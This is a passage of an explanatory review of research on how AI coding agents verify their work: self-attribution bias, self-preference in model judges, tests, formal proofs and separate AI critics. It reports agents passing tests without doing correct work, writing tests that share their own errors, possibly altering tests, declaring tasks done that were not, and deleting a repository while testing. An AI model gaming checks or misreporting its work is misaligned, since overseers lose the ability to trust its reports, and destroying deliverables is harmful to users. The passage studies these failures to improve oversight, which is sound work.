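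Testing an agent on another model's patches can overstate how well it will catch its own bad work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, for example, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that present the work as the rater's own. That result makes a follow-up question look as good as a fresh context, and a follow-up uses less compute because the model can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. In deployment, however, the agent rates patches it has just written, and it scores the wrong ones higher than it scored wrong patches in the test. A threshold that blocked nearly all the bad work in the test will therefore let more of it through.

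A better test would have the agent do new work and rate it in the format it will use in deployment, and then have the work graded independently. Fixed examples don't hide the bias completely, since it also appeared in some computer-use scenarios that the rater had not written. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it remains unknown how the bias behaves in an agent session of several hundred steps.

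### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured whether models correct an error already present in their context. If a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, a model will normally reply that it is 2. Tsui instead put the same wrong answer at the start of the model's own response and let the model continue. In one example, the model stopped without correcting the error. Other errors were faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

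On average, 14 open models without extended reasoning were 64.5% less successful at correcting an error in their own turn than the same error supplied by a user. So a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors supplied by a user would correct only about 28 of them in its own response. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model and the error are the same in both cases.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time without "Wait" and 87% of the time with it, slightly more often than with reasoning mode on. The model was able to correct its errors but usually didn't do so unless prompted.

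Tsui traces the missing habit to training data. People who write example answers for a model tend to write polished ones, without false starts. In five common training sets of this kind, the typical answer contained no words that mark a change of course, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

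Reasoning did not help in Khullar's experiments because the task was different from Tsui's. Tsui's models continued a text without being asked to review it, so the blind spot is mainly a failure to start checking. Khullar's models had been told to check and still graded too generously. A model can learn to reconsider halfway through an answer without becoming a stricter judge of the finished answer.

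The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted to make the comparison fair, so it doesn't show that a new conversation would fix most of an agent's errors. When models were shown errors that they had made naturally and left uncorrected, but that were now presented as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. At least that share had gone uncorrected because of habit. The rest could reflect missing knowledge, or errors that the model could have found but overlooked both times.

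### Self-preference, and the case that it is deserved

Self-preference is a tendency to favor one's own work over someone else's, and it can occur even when the evaluator isn't told who wrote what. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model favored its own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing strengthened their preference for it, roughly in proportion to how well they recognized it. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though Panickssery and colleagues did not claim to have proved it.

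A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this largely true in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, which tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was correct, its choice was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

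Even that 86% is not clear evidence of favoritism. A problem that a model gets wrong is hard for it, so it may judge answers to that problem badly no matter who wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favored the replacement just as much, its own authorship could not be the reason. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The conclusion held when the comparisons included only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

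The remaining tenth varied across models and tasks. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, although this result is based on only 20 problems. Several Llama models showed no self-preference on the same test. On the news summaries that started the discussion, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to favor their own inferior summaries than another model's.

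Chae and colleagues likewise found no general self-preference in unlabeled selections after accounting for each selection's quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A judge that is lenient with everyone can easily seem to favor its own work. When research agents reviewed each other's papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Kimi Code scored every agent generously and did not score its own papers highest.

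The strongest recent evidence on the other side concerns code. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio is a large multiple of a small error rate. Most other judges had ratios between about 1 and 2.

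Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to judge. In all but the easiest group of problems, its ratio stayed between 7 and 15. But they defined difficulty by how often all 12 judges went wrong, which would not capture a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5. A model that misunderstands how some code behaves can make the same mistake when writing the code and when reading it. This would look like favoritism, and it would mislead a user who relied on the verdict just as much.

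### What a fresh context can repair

The natural remedy for self-attribution bias is to move the work into a new conversation and present it as something to review. Khullar's results directly support this. They also suggest including the relevant record, because a reviewer that sees only a patch can't tell whether it does what the user asked.

Results for finding specific errors are less impressive. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), then had the same model review them. The F1 score below penalizes both missed errors and false reports.

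| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the work | 27% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 22% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single self-review was too small to distinguish from chance. Song had originally reported a clear advantage over the single self-review too, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run were unreliable. The experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh context, because the errors were planted. Even the same-session reviewer was not judging its own mistakes, and Khullar's work suggests that the bias is weakest in that situation.

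Removing the bias also doesn't add to what the model knows. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one agent wrote code, a separate call reviewed it and the agent revised it once. The final code passed 77% of the time, about the same as without any review. A reviewer running the same model may share the misconception that caused the error. The dark-mode patch from Kaddour's study failed after a fresh reviewer had given it an 82% chance of success. If success depended on the exact name that the browser engine expected, the reviewer probably knew no better than the agent that wrote the patch, but running the browser could have settled the matter.

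## How much can tests, programs and formal proofs settle?

Self-attribution bias can't change the result of a mechanical check, because the check doesn't use the agent's opinion of its own work. If a test expects 12 and the code returns 13, the test fails however confident the agent was.

Mechanical checks also tend to miss different faults than models do. A model that reviews code has learned from much the same material as the model that wrote it, so both may miss the same mistake. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that program analyzers and formal proofs avoid these shared blind spots, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. A tool that checks for memory errors can catch them in any model's code, but it won't detect that the code applies the wrong tax rate.

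### From format checks to proofs

Suppose an agent has to write a function that reads the dates on invoices from British customers, who put the day before the month. The agent's function reads the first number as the month, and swaps the two numbers only when the first is greater than 12.

A format check, the weakest mechanical check, tests only whether the output has the right form. If a function reads "05/03/2026" as 3 May 2026, the output passes because it is a real date, even if the intended date was 5 March.

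An example-based test compares a program's output for a chosen input with a known answer. Suppose the agent's test suite contains the first three dates below.

| Text on the invoice | Correct date | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 25/12/2026 | 25 December | 25 December |
| 31/01/2026 | 31 January | 31 January |
| 07/07/2026 | 7 July | 7 July |
| 05/03/2026 (not in the suite) | 5 March | 3 May |

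All three tests pass, because the first two dates trigger the swap and the third is the same either way. Yet the function misreads 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year.

A property-based test would check a rule on generated dates, often thousands of them, such as the rule that writing any date in the British format and reading it back must return the same date. Ten random dates would expose the error about 99% of the time, and nobody has to think of testing 5 March. Random inputs can miss a rare error, though. If the function's only fault were that it rejected 29 February 2000, 10,000 random dates from a 400-year span would reveal it only about 7% of the time. A program could try all 146,097 dates in that span, but most software has far too many possible inputs for that.

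Comparing new code with an older system can test behavior that no simple rule describes. The company could run its old invoice software and the new function on ten years of invoices and list every difference. This requires an older system that people trust, and it treats that system's errors as correct.

The strongest check is a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a stated property holds for every possible input. A proof checker verifies each step of the proof, which is written in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A proof of the rule about dates would cover 29 February 2000 without anyone testing that date.

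Existing code can also supply the specification for a proof, so developers don't have to write one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes existing Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation of it must satisfy. AI models translated 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook and proved the translations correct without help.

### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. To check a graph coloring, one of the puzzles in Stechly's experiments, a program only has to confirm that each pair of connected points has different colors. Finding the coloring may require searching through a huge number of combinations. When such a check exists, an agent can make many attempts and keep the first that passes, even if it is a poor judge of its own work.

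A claim is much harder to check when it covers every case. One crash proves that a program can crash, but proving that it never will requires accounting for every input. Long arguments are also hard to check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

Other checks are difficult because nobody has written down the rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that applies a discount twice may still run smoothly. Outside software, checking can mean repeating the work. To verify a market analysis, someone may have to look up the competitors'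 prices again and decide whether the agent chose the right competitors.

### Search makes agents surer, running code less so

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect how confident it is in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

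| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. Search results are noisy, and a page that seems relevant can make a wrong answer look well supported. Running code gives a definite result, such as an error message or a number that contradicts the model's reasoning.

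This modestly supports letting agents run code. Even the trained model was at least 87% confident in its wrong mathematics answers, so running code reduced its overconfidence but did not come close to removing it. The subject changed along with the tool, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference, and larger models may behave differently. The result for search is still a warning about research agents, since an agent that lists many sources may be more confident without being more accurate.

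Training can reduce the problem. When Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, calibration error fell by up to 68% and AUROC rose by up to 17%.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

An agent that writes its own tests can build its misunderstanding into them. If it misreads a British customer's invoices as American, it will write a test that expects "05/03/2026" to mean 3 May instead of 5 March, and the faulty function will pass. A property-based test that converts dates to text and back may not catch the error either. If the agent also writes the function that turns dates into text, and puts the month first there too, every date will come back unchanged. Ghanem makes the general point that errors in a specification pass every check of the work against that specification.

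Tests are more independent when the rule they check comes from somewhere other than the agent's own understanding of the task. Anthropic built an agent that reads a function's documentation and existing tests, then writes property-based tests for it. The researchers ran it on more than 100 popular Python packages, and it found a real bug in a NumPy function that generates random numbers. Finding the cause was much harder. The agent proposed the wrong fix, and the researchers had to trace the bug to an unstable calculation themselves.

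It may also help to make the agent write the check before the work. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns improvements to a harness from a few long tasks. For software repairs, the system made the agent state what the code must preserve and write a script to test for that before changing any shipped file. Together with three other changes, this raised the share of hidden test checks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed from 63.7% to 70.3%. The comparison covered only eight tasks and doesn't separate the four changes, so it is weak evidence for this one. A test written before the code can't be fitted to it, although both can still rest on the same misreading of the task.

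During development, the same system included a reviewer that re-examined every finished answer on two tests of agents' memory. On one test, the reviewer changed nine correct answers to wrong ones and fixed five wrong answers. On the other, it made six correct answers wrong and fixed two, so it was removed.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Tests written by people can also pass unacceptable work. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of those patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

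The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this rate as the most that any patch writer could expect and scaled the models' scores to it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers as judges than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

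Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which are errors a test suite is supposed to catch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly grew, but many more of the unacceptable ones passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact gap may not apply to current agents.

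Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

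OpenAI audited tasks that its o3 model had often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of all 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. METR found the reverse problem, tests that reject valid work, to be rarer. When its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found this on only one, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

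A model can pass a flawed test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. Passing that task was therefore poor evidence that the model could solve an unfamiliar problem.

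OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken too. Kaddour's study of overconfidence used this benchmark, so some of the patches it counted as failures may have been right. If 30% of the tasks were broken and every one of them had rejected a good patch, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The models predicted 73%, 77% and 61% after the work, so all three would still have been overconfident, though Claude only slightly. Grading errors also tend to pull AUROC toward 0.5, so the models may have been better at telling good patches from bad than their measured scores suggest.

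The second audit also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Reviewers working with AI agents found this fault in 4.1% of tasks, while a separate group of engineers found it in 9.4%. The figures don't show how often agents pass such tests without finishing the task, or whether they do so knowingly. Osmani also warned about agents changing the tests. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench prevent this by keeping the tests out of reach until the agent has finished, and a company can do the same with its own acceptance tests.

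### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A formal proof covers every input within its scope, but until recently writing one took too much work for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

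The project began with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. It converted these tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that programmers wrote into the code) on any input under 64 MB. The proofs therefore cover inputs that a fuzz test could miss even after trying a billion others.

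OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of these errors, in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

Besides being limited by input size, the guarantee covers only single-threaded test programs, so it doesn't extend to parts of a library that those programs never call. It also applies only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Finally, it depends on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.

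More importantly, software that never crashes can still be wrong. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could be proved never to crash. The project could prove more about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, because people had long before written and published a zlib standard. Claude showed that the code conforms to it. Much of the software that companies ask agents to write has no such standard.

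The software that a proved program runs on can also have faults. *Who watches the watchers* describes a different version of zlib with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Fuzzing it exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. The proof was still valid, but it did not cover the runtime.

### Does the statement say what was meant?

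A proof checker confirms that a proof supports a statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement expresses what people wanted. The round-trip rule for dates is true of both the American and the British functions, so proving it would not have protected the customer. The statement would also have to specify that the day comes first, and only someone who knew where the invoices came from could add that.

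The longer the statement, the more work this leaves for people. Fermat's Last Theorem, a very favorable case, holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2026, Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof, with 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the goal. A mathematician who reads that line and trusts the proof checker can know that the theorem is true without reading the rest. Reading that line isn't enough to understand the argument, however. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard still has a grant to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

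Software specifications are longer. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a person may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to check the statements for a complete protocol. Its staff still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, and they made it easier still by having Claude place each formal statement beside its English version.

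*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case, in which Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone later steals a key. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. They amount to only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but that is still a lot to read. A person guides the agent that writes the specifications, while other agents work on the proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification, so a prover can't succeed by changing the goal.

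A specification can also describe a simplified version of the software. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes an attempt to prove that a blockchain's rules would always leave accounts with enough money to pay fees. The attempt exposed a design error before anyone had written the program. But the resulting proof was about a model of the rules, and it took a second proof to show that the actual C++ function matched the model.

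If an agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three can share one misunderstanding. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two employees of a formal-verification company, discuss a case in *The proof is in the spec* in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude formalize one of the company's own software toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find errors, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because nobody has settled what "correct" means. They expect that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty will lie in choosing the specification and its assumptions.

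Models can also help write specifications. According to ScienceToStartup, which summarizes research papers, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of small programs in Lean. The benchmark's scoring, which tests whether a specification is equivalent to a reference version, accepted 81.3% on the part of the benchmark that was correct. Short, clearly described exercises are a favorable test, and even there the reference specifications contained mistakes. For a payroll system, an employer would also have to decide what the program should do when two overtime rules conflict, because no proof checker can work that out from the code.

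## Does a separate AI reviewer do better than the agent checking itself?

Most tasks that companies give agents have no complete test suite or formal specification. For these tasks, an operator can make the agent check itself more thoroughly or add a separate AI reviewer that decides what to test and runs the tests itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these options directly in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They added 17 checks, one at a time, to the same harness and ran it with seven coding models from Chinese companies. They used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as configuring a web server, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times, and the benchmarks' own tests determined which attempts succeeded.

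### Four points at which to check

Two of the designs add a paragraph to the agent's initial instructions, telling it to run its finished work as a user would, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong.

Three designs send the agent reminders after it edits files, while it is still working. Without reminders, agents rarely stopped to check their work. On Terminal-Bench, 6% to 14% of turns with an edit were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit.

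Eight designs put a gate at the end. When the agent tries to finish, the harness sends it another message, and the agent continues in the same conversation with all its earlier reasoning in view. The mildest message is a request to reread its changes, and others are requests to run them. The harshest is a claim that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete." No such pass took place, and the harness sends the message whether the work is right or wrong. Some versions also trigger the gate once 80% of the time limit has passed, even if the agent hasn't tried to finish.

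In the last four designs, a separate critic starts in a fresh context. It sees the task and the agent's changes, and in two designs it also sees the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The critic lists the task's requirements and tests each one by running commands in the agent's workspace, but it may not alter the work. If it objects, the agent gets the critic's findings and one chance to revise.

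| Where the check happens | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Gate at completion | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times for gates that reject |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

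The gains are averages over the seven models, which solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks without added checks. The best gate, an early version of the false rejection, almost matched the best critic on SWE-bench but cost about 50% more than using no check. Agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps after the rejection, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect their changes, and those extra steps use the more expensive coding model.

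The critic cost little partly because Zhang and colleagues chose a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a fifth as much per token as the two largest Qwen models it reviewed. A company that used its most expensive model as the critic would pay more than the amounts reported here.

### How far the result can be trusted

With about 90 attempts per model on each benchmark, one extra success raises a score by about a point. If the attempts were independent, the difference between two scores near 60% would have a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the results for individual models could be due to chance. The averages are more reliable, but one model can skew them. On SWE-bench, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points from separate review. Without Kimi, the average gain from critics drops to between 2 and 5 points, which is less than the 6.7 points that the best completion gate gave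 the other six models. The Terminal-Bench result doesn't depend on one model, since the best critic design there helped all seven, by 5 to 16 points.

The tasks were also a deliberate mix of easy, medium and hard, so a check could help more than it would on tasks that agents nearly always get right.

A third test used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or an interactive 3D lamp. Human raters compared versions made with and without a check, without knowing which was which. With a critic, the share who preferred the checked version was 13 to 24 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the unchecked one. With the other kinds of check, the difference was between −3 and 3 points. Most of the critic's lead came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose margin was 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged about 4 to 13 points.

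The same critic model reviewed the work of all seven agents, and none of the agents used that model. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context, which should reduce self-attribution bias, and how much came from using a different model.

### What self-checks broke and the critic caught

Telling an agent to test its work can make the work worse. One Terminal-Bench task requires a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages. Qwen3.7-Max, following initial instructions to test everything, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also deleted the script that published the pages. It rebuilt the setup but failed the final test. It passed when run without those instructions. Kimi failed the same task after a completion gate prompted it to test again and it left trial content on both branches.

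In both cases the agent experimented on the work it was supposed to deliver. The critic's instructions forbid this and require it to keep any test files in a temporary folder. An operator could give an agent the same rule for its own checks, though none of the 17 designs tested that.

Agents also checked the wrong thing. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. After a reminder, it confirmed that its version gave the same output as the original and ran in under a second instead of four minutes. But the new query took 0.82 seconds, and the task's hidden test allowed only about 0.64.

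The critic's best catch was in a task to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python with identical behavior. Qwen3.7-Max compared the two programs on valid and invalid transactions, found no difference and reported that it was done. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored the balance in a field without a sign, so it dropped the minus sign. The Python program kept it, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the task. In a run without a critic, the same model declared success after its own comparisons but failed the task.

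A correct objection helps only if the agent has time to act on it. In a task about canceling background jobs, the critic found that the program didn't finish cleaning up after itself, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent could finish fixing the problem.

Giving the critic the agent's full record didn't clearly help. With the full record, gains were larger on Terminal-Bench and smaller on the visual tasks, and results on SWE-bench were mixed. The full record also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes.

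### More critics or more rounds

On Terminal-Bench, they also tried several critics at once and several rounds of review and revision.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

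The first critic added 5.9 points and the next three together added 3.1. Four critics take less work than four rounds because the agent collects all the objections and revises once, instead of starting work again after each review. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### A reviewer can help without being reliable

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report a much less favorable result in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code without knowing who had written it. Each wrong implementation came with a correct one by the same author for the same request, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models and three from Chinese companies accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter,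 but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

For every reviewer, the acceptance rates for correct and wrong code were at most about 15 percentage points apart. If a reviewer accepted 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code, for example, its approval would multiply the odds that the code is correct by only about 1.2.

This was a hard test. Agents in the study usually submitted code after their own tests had passed, so the obvious mistakes were probably gone. Because the pairs were matched, a reviewer gained nothing from recognizing a difficult request and had to find the flaw. The two studies also used the reviewer's verdict differently. Cuadron and Gupta scored it as a final decision, while Zhang's critic could only send the agent back to work.

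Sending correct work back to an agent for repair seems to do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% still passed after the repair round. A reviewer with poor judgment can therefore improve an agent's results if it catches enough of the wrong work, though nobody should rely on its approval.

The amount of detail in the feedback also matters. In the main experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Without feedback, they completed 51% of the chains. A message that said only "verification failed", sent after each request that failed the hidden tests, raised this to 59%. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The COBOL critic gave this kind of detail by showing the agent an input and the wrong record that resulted.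 However, repairs also increased the share of chains in which working code later broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Reviewers that only read code help less. In *Adversarial Review*, one such reviewer made no difference on programming problems, and adding a second independent reviewer didn't help either (the pass rate was 75%, against 77% with no review). Adding a critic that challenged the reviewer's findings before the writer saw them raised the pass rate to 87%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same arrangement solved 75.2% of tasks instead of 71.6%, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

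It also created new problems. In one code review, the critic pointed out a real fault, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Requiring both to cite code for their claims improved the reviews. In a repair task, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the critic didn't challenge the question. The agent then added a feature nobody had asked for, and its patch failed. A specific but speculative objection may be more dangerous than an ordinary false alarm, because the agent may build something in response.

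### OpenAI's code reviewer

Few benchmarks measure what developers do with a reviewer's comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex coding agent and uses on every internal pull request. This reviewer judges finished changes, unlike a model that approves an agent's actions before they run.

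Earlier AI reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines. That is fast, but a change can look fine and still break code elsewhere. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Training the model specifically for review improved its reviews further.

A reviewer also has to decide which of its findings to mention. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximize this quantity:

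P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste 120 minutes if it got through, a developer needs 10 minutes to check the reviewer's comment, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes on needless changes. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of being right, the comment saves an average of 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. It is worth making whenever the chance is above 21%. For a fault that would waste only 15 minutes, the chance would have to be above 86%. A typo that would waste 5 minutes isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes 10.

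It is easy to underestimate how long a check takes. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls thinking that Codex's comments on familiar code were wrong and finding out only after an hour of digging that Codex was right. If each check takes an hour, a comment on even the 120-minute bug needs a 57% chance of being right to be worth making. The formula also needs an accurate estimate of that chance, and models tend to overestimate it when reviewing code. If the reviewer estimates a 90% chance of being right about the 15-minute fault and the true chance is 50%, the comment loses 12.5 minutes on average.

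OpenAI deliberately favored precision, the share of reported problems that are real, over recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. Developers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing, and then it catches no bugs. For the automated checks it uses in training, OpenAI favors recall instead, because a false alarm there wastes nobody's time. A reviewer that favors precision misses more real problems, so a review without comments is weak evidence that the code is right. Trębacz reports that some people had already begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy.

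The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud agent writes entirely on its own. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These rates are a useful measure of whether developers find the comments worth acting on, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy, because an author may accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. They also don't measure what the reviewer missed in the other 64% of Codex's pull requests.

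A separate test measured recall on bugs that people at OpenAI had already confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But as its token budget shrank, its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it might have the same blind spots in both jobs, but the bugs in that code might also be harder to find. The test included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had first pointed out, so it can't measure how many bugs both reviewers miss.

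### Microsoft's verifier for computer-use agents

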